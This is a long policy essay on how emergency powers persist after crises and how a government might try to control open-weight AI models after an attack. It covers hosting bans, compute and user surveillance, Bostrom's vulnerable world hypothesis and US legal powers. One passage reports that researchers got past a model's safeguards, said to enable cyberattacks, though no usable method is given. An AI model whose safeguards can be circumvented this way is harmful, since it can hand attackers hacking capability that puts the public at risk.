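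In follow-up surveys in 2003 and 2004, general support for civil liberties had risen slightly, but 62 per cent of respondents thought the PATRIOT Act would make the country more secure. A government that acts within two months of a crisis can thus pass a law that the public might not have demanded a year later but sees no urgent reason to repeal.

Americans' trust in the federal government has mostly stayed near 20 per cent in the 2020s, so a president might find the public harder to persuade after an AI-enabled attack than Bush did. But trust could rise quickly, as it did in 2001. The kind of attack may also matter. *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance* reviews research suggesting that distress often turns into support for undemocratic measures when the authorities cannot confront the perpetrators directly. Anonymous attackers using a downloaded model would fit that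 description.

### France, 2015–2017

The official end of an emergency is a poor guide to what happened to the powers. France ended its emergency but kept many of the measures. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* notes that Egypt's emergency lasted from 1981 to 2012. The Egyptian government used it to rule. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, counted 25 American national emergencies that had lasted ten years or more by about 2018, as quoted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. Most of those support sanctions on foreigners, and few Americans notice them.

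On 13 November 2015, Islamic State attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law, which let the authorities search homes and confine people to a district or a house without first asking a judge. Within weeks, the authorities had put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest ahead of the Paris climate summit.

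France's state of emergency was supposed to last 12 days, but Parliament kept renewing it. On 14 July 2016, President Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week the National Assembly voted 489 to 26 to extend the emergency for another six months. That majority would have been large enough even under the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's proposal that each renewal should need a bigger vote than the last.

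The emergency expired on 1 November 2017, just after Parliament had moved several of its powers into ordinary law. Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* lists powers to restrict movement without a warrant, close places of worship, and set up security perimeters. The new versions were milder in some respects, and police now needed a judge's permission to search a home. Parliament extended the 2017 law's sunset clause and then removed it in 2021, so a measure that was first meant to last 12 days became permanent in less than six years.

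The courts did little to prevent this. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, promised to apply its strictest review, but Johnson reports that judges used a lower standard for nearly half of the measures. The burden also fell disproportionately on Muslims, so most voters had little personal reason to object. Hollande did not get everything he asked for, however. In March 2016 he abandoned an amendment that would have written the state of emergency into the constitution, because the two houses of parliament could not agree on a linked proposal to strip convicted terrorists of their citizenship.

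### COVID-19

The pandemic produced far more emergencies than any terrorist campaign. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared one. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, concluded that political incentives largely explained which governments did so, and that many used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. Counts of formal emergencies miss part of what executives did, because some governments acted without declaring one. India imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree, and Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees.

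In 2020, *Pandemic Backsliding*, a briefing from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, warned that 48 countries had a high risk of democratic decline. But many of the most intrusive rules later ended. England lifted its last domestic restrictions in February 2022, Italy's state of emergency ended that March, and the United States ended its national emergency in April 2023. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that democracies were substantially more likely to have unlawful pandemic emergencies, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The risk was also higher in countries with stronger rule of law, possibly because they have more rules that a government acting in a hurry can break.

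Lockdowns were unusually easy to reverse. They burdened nearly everyone daily, including government supporters and business owners, and the public could judge from vaccination and hospital figures when the danger had receded. Powers with less obvious burdens lasted longer. Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree in March 2020, and when the pandemic emergency was ending in 2022, his government declared a new one over the war in Ukraine. Singapore's government admitted in January 2021 that police could use data from its contact-tracing programme in criminal investigations, despite earlier assurances that the data were only for tracing infections. It then passed a law limiting that use to serious crimes.

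### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015, less than three weeks after the Paris attacks, a married couple inspired by the Islamic State killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used but could not unlock it. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let investigators guess the passcode without the phone erasing its contents. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would endanger every iPhone user.

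The government had a sympathetic case and a court order. In a Pew Research Center poll, 51 per cent of Americans said Apple should comply and 38 per cent said it should not. Yet in March the FBI paid a contractor to unlock the phone and dropped the case. Two senators circulated a draft bill to make companies decrypt data when a court ordered it, but the White House declined to support it and they never introduced it.

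This case concerns whether an attack creates a new power, not whether such a power lasts. As in 2001, the government wanted access to encrypted data and Congress did not require companies to provide it. Apple was rich and popular, and could make its case publicly in court. The FBI also got into the phone with a contractor's help, which removed the urgency. American politics partly explains the outcome, since Britain in 2016 and Australia in 2018 passed laws that let officials order companies to help them access protected data. Britain reportedly used its law in 2025 to demand access to Apple users' encrypted backups.

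### Which powers are likely to last

The most direct statistical evidence comes from the study of 850 emergencies, in which larger grants of power to the executive were associated with slower recovery. The cases suggest that secrecy also helps powers last. The telephone programme under Section 215 ran for years before the public knew about it, whereas everyone knew about lockdowns. But France debated its emergency powers in public and still kept them. Most of the burden there fell on a minority, which may help a power last almost as much as secrecy does.

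Repeated attacks also make powers harder to give up. The attack in Nice led France to reverse, within hours, a decision to end its state of emergency, and the study of 79 countries suggests that further attacks during an emergency are common. Peltz found that independent high courts can help, but French judges were often timid in using their authority to review the measures. The evidence on new agencies is weaker. The Department of Homeland Security still exists, as Higgs would expect. The agency that ran America's railways also survived until 1939, but after losing control of the trains in 1920 it only settled claims left over from the war.

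Governments more readily give up powers that are expensive to use, inconvenience a majority or have a recognisable end point. A well-funded opponent can stop some powers from being created, especially if investigators have another way to get what they need. After an attack blamed on an open-weight model, a ban on hosting such models would hurt identifiable companies, which could lobby for its repeal and challenge it in court. Routine monitoring of rented computers would have no visible effect on most voters, so it is more likely to last than a ban.

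## Why weights that cannot be recalled shift control towards surveillance

A government that fears a closed model can order the developer to switch it off. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to bar every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

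The officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the evidence was far too thin to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and complained that the letter gave no details. The measure took effect immediately, and the government could reverse it just as easily. The administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, and Anthropic said customers would regain access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

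Withdrawing a model is the easiest measure to reverse, but officials cannot withdraw an open-weight model because copies stay on other people's computers. If they still want to act after an attack, they have to target what surrounds the model: the websites that distribute it, the computers that run it, the materials an attacker needs, or the people who use it. An attempt to control one product can therefore become control over a large number of people.

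Developers of closed models also monitor their users. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. But those customers chose the service and can leave it, whereas a state that searched private computers for copies of a banned model would be monitoring people who had not consented.

Officials can also decide to tolerate the copies. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reported in July 2026 that US officials acknowledged they could not realistically remove or block Chinese models that people had already downloaded, and that Washington was moving from outright bans towards compliance rules. Officials seemed resigned to the copies at a time without a crisis, but that position would be much harder to defend in the week after a mass-casualty attack.

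### From websites to users

The least intrusive step is to order hosting sites such as Hugging Face to delete the model. This affects a few companies directly and would stop many casual users and newcomers. The government could also order commercial services that run open models to stop offering this one, which would affect a lot of ordinary use. Chinese models, for example, handle 45 to 46 per cent of the enterprise traffic that passes through OpenRouter, a service that connects businesses to many models. But a careful attacker is unlikely to depend on a service that can cut him off.

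Deletion fails against anyone who already has the file, and one holder is enough to put it back into circulation. Suppose that 10,000 people have a copy and that each, independently, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reposting it. The chance that none of them does is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about one in 22,000

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general point in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that as more people become able to act on their own, the chance that at least one of them will do so approaches certainty. Altered versions also make models harder to restrict. In July 2026, the Atlantic Council asked how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

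The next step is to control large computing clusters. A government could require cloud companies to identify their customers and report what they run. There are few places to watch. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures showing that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. This monitoring could catch someone running hundreds of copies of a model at once or training a new one, but it would not cover home computers.

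Monitoring cloud companies would miss an attacker running a small model on a laptop. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see them. Fewer tasks also need a cluster. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Some people will also get round controls on chips. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months.

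Controls on dangerous materials are more intrusive but affect fewer people. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought a crude atomic bomb alarmingly simple to design. An amateur's main obstacle is getting plutonium, which is hard to make and which governments control by treaty. Controls on pathogens and laboratory equipment also work no matter which model an attacker has consulted. Since the 2001 anthrax letters, American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess the staff who will have access to them, and federal agencies vet those staff too. Bostrom suggests extending such checks and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers.

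Material controls are probably the best answer to a biological attack that a model helped to plan, although a plotter can look for a country with laxer rules. They do nothing about malicious software, which needs no special materials, and little about bombs made from common chemicals. If the crisis were the hypothetical attack on forty hospitals, officials could not respond by restricting access to a material.

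The remaining option is to control the users. A government could require a licence to hold a capable model, make operating systems search for unlicensed copies, or have software scan what people ask their models and report suspicious requests. This could in principle reach an attacker with a laptop, whom the other measures miss, but it would mean examining everyone, because nobody has a list of who holds a copy. It would still fail against a computer that is never connected to the internet, unless the police searched the house or put a camera in the room.

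Each time a ban visibly fails, officials have a reason to try something more intrusive, but opponents also have a good argument for repeal. The outcome depends partly on whether the attacks continue. A single attack followed by a year without others would favour repeal, while a second attack with the same model would make searches of private computers much easier to propose.

### Whether a ban would push use out of sight

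*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes how the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models in July 2026. Most of the industry opposed the idea in an open letter organised by Nvidia. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence had attracted attention. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, had still not signed at the end of July, though it said it opposed a ban.

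Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the most detailed case that restriction would backfire. If people lose legal access and have no supervised alternative, many will turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. Activity that was partly auditable then becomes impossible to audit. Poorer countries would lose most, because few have the computers to train their own models, and open-weight models are one of the main ways they can run capable AI without depending on a foreign company.

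The evidence for this displacement is suggestive but indirect. Gomes points to chip smuggling, which shows that people evade controls on hardware that is valuable and hard to copy. Weights should be easier to smuggle, since they are only a file. He also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees in their organisations were using forbidden AI tools. Those employees wanted to finish their work faster and faced a reprimand at worst, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what people would do if they risked prison.

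A ban can also have some effect even when displacement is large. If nine in ten users gave up a forbidden model and the tenth hid it, the authorities would know less about each remaining user but would have far fewer users to find. Whether that helps depends on who hides the model. A determined attacker or an activist who fears the government would hide it, while a hospital that used it to summarise patient records would obey the ban.

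Others object that the controls would be ineffective. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers' identities, which defeats the purpose of open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. In Lawfare, opponents of an outright ban on foreign open-weight models stress that American companies would lose cheap systems that they can run on their own hardware and that have proved useful in cybersecurity. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

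Gomes would permit wide release and put the supervision into the chips. A chip with "attestation" can prove to an inspector what it is running, and governments could limit the computing power available to any work without such proof. He concedes that older chips lack the feature and that the system would need protections for civil liberties. The risk to civil liberties is serious, because governments could later extend a system designed for data centres to the chips in ordinary computers. His proposal would keep models legal and widely available, but its reliance on built-in monitoring brings opponents of a ban closer to its supporters.

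### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper extends this reasoning to the most extreme case, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which white balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black one would be the technology that destroys civilisation. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back by undoing an invention.

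According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
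- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of cooperation between states.
- People and governments have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, some 400,000 times the death toll of 11 September 2001. Bostrom calls even those attacks insignificantly small by the standards of his paper. The hospital attack would therefore be no evidence that the hypothesis is true, though a frightened minister could easily apply its reasoning to a much smaller danger.

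Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In this scenario, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists make it too. The government bans nuclear research, and the banned researchers work out why. After several cities are destroyed, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, and enforce the ban with paid informants, police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the other one society collapses into civil war.

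The government in this story first tries to control information, then materials, and finally people. Like Szilard's discovery, published weights can no longer be kept secret. More importantly, unlike his discovery, no known model lets an individual destroy a city. An attacker who has downloaded a model still needs a pathogen, explosives or a vulnerable computer system, so the earlier measures still have some value.

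Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the group that no threat of punishment would deter. That is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each could destroy a city, catching most of them afterwards would not prevent the destruction. States would need "preventive policing", the ability to watch citizens closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

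To show what such surveillance might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone has to wear a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device around the neck with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. The system would not need to break encryption, since the cameras would record whatever appeared on people's screens. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

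He suggests two ways a society might reach universal surveillance. It could drift there as monitoring becomes cheaper and more convenient. Or a danger could become obvious enough to "scare states into taking extreme measures, such as launching a crash program" to build it. He expects this second route mainly after several spectacular disasters. Without such evidence of a danger, he thinks the political will may never appear.

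Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He argues that it gives one reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, but he also lists several dangers of both and says that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. Critics sometimes read the paper as a plea for a police state despite these qualifications.

### A hundred plotters among 100 million users

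Even a government that accepted the price would have to find the plotters. The following figures are illustrative, because nobody has published reliable error rates for a system of this kind. Suppose that the authorities monitor 100 million users of AI models and that 100 of them are planning an attack, which is one in a million, as in Bostrom's estimate. The system flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

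true alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

A system that sounds almost perfect is thus wrong about more than 99.9 per cent of the people it flags, so the police could not reasonably arrest anyone, or even search a home, based on an alarm alone. They would need to investigate each case first. At 40 hours a case, this would take about four million hours, or a year's full-time work for some 2,200 investigators.

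A rich country could afford that. The greater harm would be to the 100,000 innocent people, who would disproportionately be virologists, security researchers, crime novelists and journalists who cover terrorism, because they ask questions that resemble a plotter's. The system would also miss one plotter, and making it sensitive enough to catch him would normally cause more false alarms.

The result also depends on how often the system assesses users. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them every month, it will raise 1.2 million false alarms a year, while the number of plotters remains 100.

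AI could make the investigations much cheaper, but it would not by itself change the proportion of innocent people among the suspects, which depends only on the share of plotters among the people monitored and on the two error rates. A second AI that reads the same messages will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Better evidence would help, such as a record that the user had also tried to buy a pathogen. The table changes one assumption at a time:

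| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Innocent people flagged per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100,000 | 1,010 |
| AI makes each investigation 99 per cent cheaper | 99 | 100,000 | 1,010 |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.01 per cent | 99 | 10,000 | 101 |
| Only 10 of the users are plotters | 10 | 100,000 | 10,100 |
| A ban leaves 1 million users, including all 100 plotters | 99 | 1,000 | 10 |

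Cheap review may even make matters worse by putting more innocent people under suspicion. When each case took a detective a week, the police had to choose their suspects carefully. If a case costs a few dollars, they can afford to investigate on weaker grounds.

Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The system in the example would have to be ten times more accurate to reach that ratio. After an attack that killed fifty people, the public would presumably accept far fewer wrongful imprisonments per plotter, at least once it knew how many there were.

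The last row is the best argument for combining a ban with surveillance, because a much larger share of the people still using the models after a ban would be plotting something. But this argument assumes that the authorities can still see them. If Gomes is right about displacement, those million users are the ones who have taken the most trouble to hide. The police would also come to treat possession of a model as a sign of guilt, although only one in 10,000 people who kept one would be plotting anything.

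### How many people want mass destruction

If enough people have the means to destroy a city, someone among them will want to, even if that motive is very rare. Many critics doubt that thousands of people would do so if they could. Terrorists have mostly preferred guns and bombs, and Greenblatt, who estimated the death toll from open-weight models, agreed that potential bioterrorists are rare. Bostrom replies that both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

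Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of willing attackers would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be, so devastating civilisation might take one attacker, ten, or several thousand. If each tenfold range is equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only when the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, which is 5 to 10 per cent of the possibilities if they span three to six such ranges. This matches Bostrom's estimate of how much the risk would fall.

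The arithmetic is sound for a hypothetical technology, but it applies poorly to today's models. When an attack needs a competent team, a laboratory and months of work, few people can carry it out, and reducing their number further would make the danger much smaller. Bostrom's figure of one in a million is also a judgment of what is plausible, not the result of counting real plots. If the true number is much lower, mass surveillance is harder to justify, because there is less to prevent and, as the table shows, more innocent people are flagged for each plotter caught.

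### Whether defences can keep up

How dangerous a technology is depends on its surroundings. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much easier to live with where there are fire-resistant materials and fire brigades. Likewise, whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. What he calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis" is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. It holds that capabilities which make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even without new forms of policing. Nielsen does not claim that this is true. He takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously, but calls universal surveillance an extreme answer and suspects that there are other solutions.

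Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that technical safeguards, a better-prepared society and new standards could make open-weight models safer. Open models can also help defenders. One helped after the Hugging Face breach, and the company said it had done in hours what would usually take days. Most victims of an attack obey the law, so a ban on open models would take that tool away from them.

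Bostrom accepts much of this. He wants governments and scientists to speed up protective technologies, such as air filtration and the monitoring of disease outbreaks, and to slow down dangerous ones. But he worries that a dangerous technology may arrive before the defence against it, and that some weapons may never have an adequate defence. A blogger might explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, leaving the world hours or days to respond.

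This worry should count more for some kinds of attack than others. Engineers can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, so a cyberattack usually leaves time to respond, if organisations install the fix. A new vaccine takes months at best, and an engineered pathogen could spread around the world in that time. The case for monitoring people before an attack is therefore strongest for biology, though biology is also where controls on materials offer the best alternative to monitoring.

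### Surveillance as a catastrophic risk

Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, far more than all the terrorist attacks in history. A state that could see every citizen's screen would be well equipped to crush the opposition that might stop such a policy. It would also have a reason to prevent change, because a government that must never lose control of a dangerous technology can treat any challenge to its power as a threat to survival. If one such system covered the whole world, people would have no other country to flee to or learn from.

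Bostrom acknowledges this danger, writing that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. His partial remedy is "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must consent before the system operates and each official sees only what the task requires. Nielsen asks whether engineers and lawyers could design "provably beneficial" surveillance, with very strong guarantees that it would stop catastrophes and leave people at least as free as they are now. He is encouraged that Apple does much less harm than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, even though it knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical citizen. He also expects easy improvements, because most existing surveillance systems operate with little outside oversight.

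The comparison with Apple is weakened by the fact that Apple cannot imprison anyone and its customers can buy another phone. The American telephone records programme is a closer comparison, and its safeguards failed for more than two years without the supervising judges knowing. Although nobody has tried structured transparency on anything like this scale, it might have caught the failure sooner because it builds the limits into the system instead of relying on officials to report their own mistakes.

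Such a design would take years, and a government that began the day after an attack would not wait for it. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He suggests that a careful project begun in a calm period might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making a hastier, less well-intentioned project unnecessary, but he admits that it could also increase that risk. A finished system would pass to each new government, including one that took office during a panic and had never agreed to the limits.

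## Legal routes to emergency government control of AI

A U.S. president who wanted to act within hours of an attack would have to use existing laws. Congress wrote the main ones for wars, sanctions and arms exports, and they give the government far more power over companies than over files people have already downloaded.

| Legal power | What triggers it | Effect on weights already published |
|---|---|---|
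| National Emergencies Act | A presidential declaration | None by itself, but it activates other statutes |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Could bar dealings with a foreign developer, unless weights count as exempt information |
| Export controls | A Commerce Department decision, with no declared emergency | Very little, since published software is generally exempt |
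| Defense Production Act | A presidential finding about national defence | None on existing copies, but could redirect the chips and cloud services that run them |
| Seizure of a company | In practice, authority from Congress | None on existing copies |

### Declaring a national emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares an emergency, but it grants almost no powers itself. A declaration makes available powers in well over a hundred other statutes, and the president must name the ones being used. The act does not define an emergency, so the president largely decides whether one exists. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Donald Trump vetoed such a resolution in 2019,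 when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a "state or threat of war" close or take over any facility for wire communication, with compensation for the owners. No court has decided whether this power covers the servers of a website such as Hugging Face. If it does, using it would be the bluntest way to stop Americans downloading a model, but it would not affect copies they already have. An attack by a few Americans acting alone would also be hard to present as a threat of war.

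### Sanctions law after the tariff ruling

Presidents have mostly declared emergencies to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. Under the act, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and can then block, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest.

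President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not allow this. The majority read the act as authorizing only the specific actions it lists, which do not include taxing imports.

The list includes prohibiting transactions, so the ruling does little to protect a foreign AI developer. After an attack that used Kimi K3, a president could probably bar American companies from doing business with its developer, Moonshot AI. The act would be much harder to apply to an American model used by an American attacker, because neither the threat nor the property would be foreign.

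Chief Justice Roberts went further and argued that a president needs clear authority from Congress to exercise any highly consequential power, even under an emergency statute. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough, so lower courts do not have to apply Roberts's stricter test to an emergency order about AI.

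One of the act's exemptions, the Berman Amendment, could matter a great deal for open weights. It bars a president from using the act to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", such as films and publications. Two federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The exemption did not constrain Congress, which passed a law aimed at the app in 2024 that the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025.

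Whether model weights count as informational materials is unsettled. They are numbers that only a computer can use, but a language model's weights also store much of what people have written. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that Anthropic's Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify.

Executive Order 13873 of 2019 uses the act to keep out technology that foreign adversaries could exploit. The same essay finds the order a poor basis for restricting an American model, because it was designed for imports. The order would therefore fit a Chinese open-weight model much better, though the exemption for information would still apply.

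### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government can impose export controls without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence to export a particular item, and the requirement takes effect at once. Officials had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

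Mythos and Fable were versions of the same system. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations since April because of its hacking ability. Fable, the public version with extra safeguards, was on the market for three days. It came out on 9 June, according to a timeline in the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

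The letter did not settle who was right. It cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it covered foreign nationals everywhere. As Harvard Law Review points out, it also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The legal argument was also weak when applied to hosted models. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights. Officials could respond that a foreign company can train a rival model on the answers to millions of questions, a process called distillation. The export rules weaken that response, because they exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the deemed-export rule even though engineers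 can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. A week later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Withdrawing an order usually ends a lawsuit against it, so the courts may not decide for some time whether using a model over the internet is an export.

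Officials dropped the export control order but kept a say in who could use Mythos 5, the stronger model. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 would return gradually, Mythos 5 could go to American organisations, and Anthropic would coordinate with the government on giving it to others. This fits Leicht's observation that interventions usually leave something in place.

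Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers model weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself, not merely access to it. But once a developer has published them, an exemption for widely available software probably applies. In January 2025 the Biden administration added some closed models' weights to the control list but, as Gomes notes, excluded weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025.

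Officials could send a letter to an American developer just before it published a model, though the developer would argue that the exemption exists to protect publication. They could not do the same to a developer in Beijing, because a file that originates in China is not an American export. Export law is therefore nearly useless after a release and most useful before one, when there has been no attack to justify using it.

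### The Defense Production Act threat

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. A president can use it to promote "national defense" without first declaring an emergency. The act defines that term broadly enough to include preparing for emergencies and protecting critical infrastructure. The act is temporary, but Congress has extended it many times. The extension in force in early 2026 ran through September.

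On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted all the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", and gave the company until that Friday to agree.

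The least controversial power in Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders before anyone else's. The Pentagon uses this power regularly. Title I also authorizes the president to make companies accept contracts and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities". Officials used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium, but presidents have used it very little since then, so nobody knows how broadly courts would let them apply it.

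Hegseth's chances of winning depended on what he was demanding. If he wanted the same model on different contract terms, the act's broad language on allocation gave him a reasonable case, though Anthropic could have answered that a model without those contractual limits was a product it did not sell. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards, his case was weaker. By default, the regulations let companies refuse to supply things they do not make, and a court might also have found that forced retraining compelled the company to express values it rejected. In 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone for investigators, but the government relied on a much vaguer law in that case, so the comparison only partly helps Anthropic.

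Rozenshtein thought the threat might work even if it would have failed in court. A company that defies an order under the act risks criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary block, which can come within days.

Anthropic did not give in. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", the first time an American company had received that designation, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic went to court. Rozenshtein had pointed out the contradiction in calling a company a security risk while threatening to force it to supply the government.

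The dispute was about a closed model. A defence department that wants a model without the developer's restrictions can download an open-weight one. After an attack with an open model, the act would be more useful against the companies that rent out computers. The president could try to use the allocation power to decide who gets scarce chips and cloud capacity. A less conspicuous option is Title VII of the act, which covers information-gathering. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. A later president could try to make cloud companies report which models their customers run. Such an order would not seize property or block sales, but it could start the routine monitoring that tends to outlast a crisis.

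### Whether weights are speech

A ban on publishing or hosting weights would also have to survive the First Amendment, whichever statute the president used. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour, reasoning that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court ruled again. The opinion is therefore not binding, but other courts have followed much of its reasoning.

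Supporters of open models often cite the Bernstein case to argue that weights are speech too, a view Rozenshtein (2024) rejects in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that even an expert cannot understand billions of numbers by reading them, and that people publish weights mainly so that computers can run them. He accepts that people can learn about a model by examining its weights, but argues that this is not enough to make the weights speech, quoting the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank.

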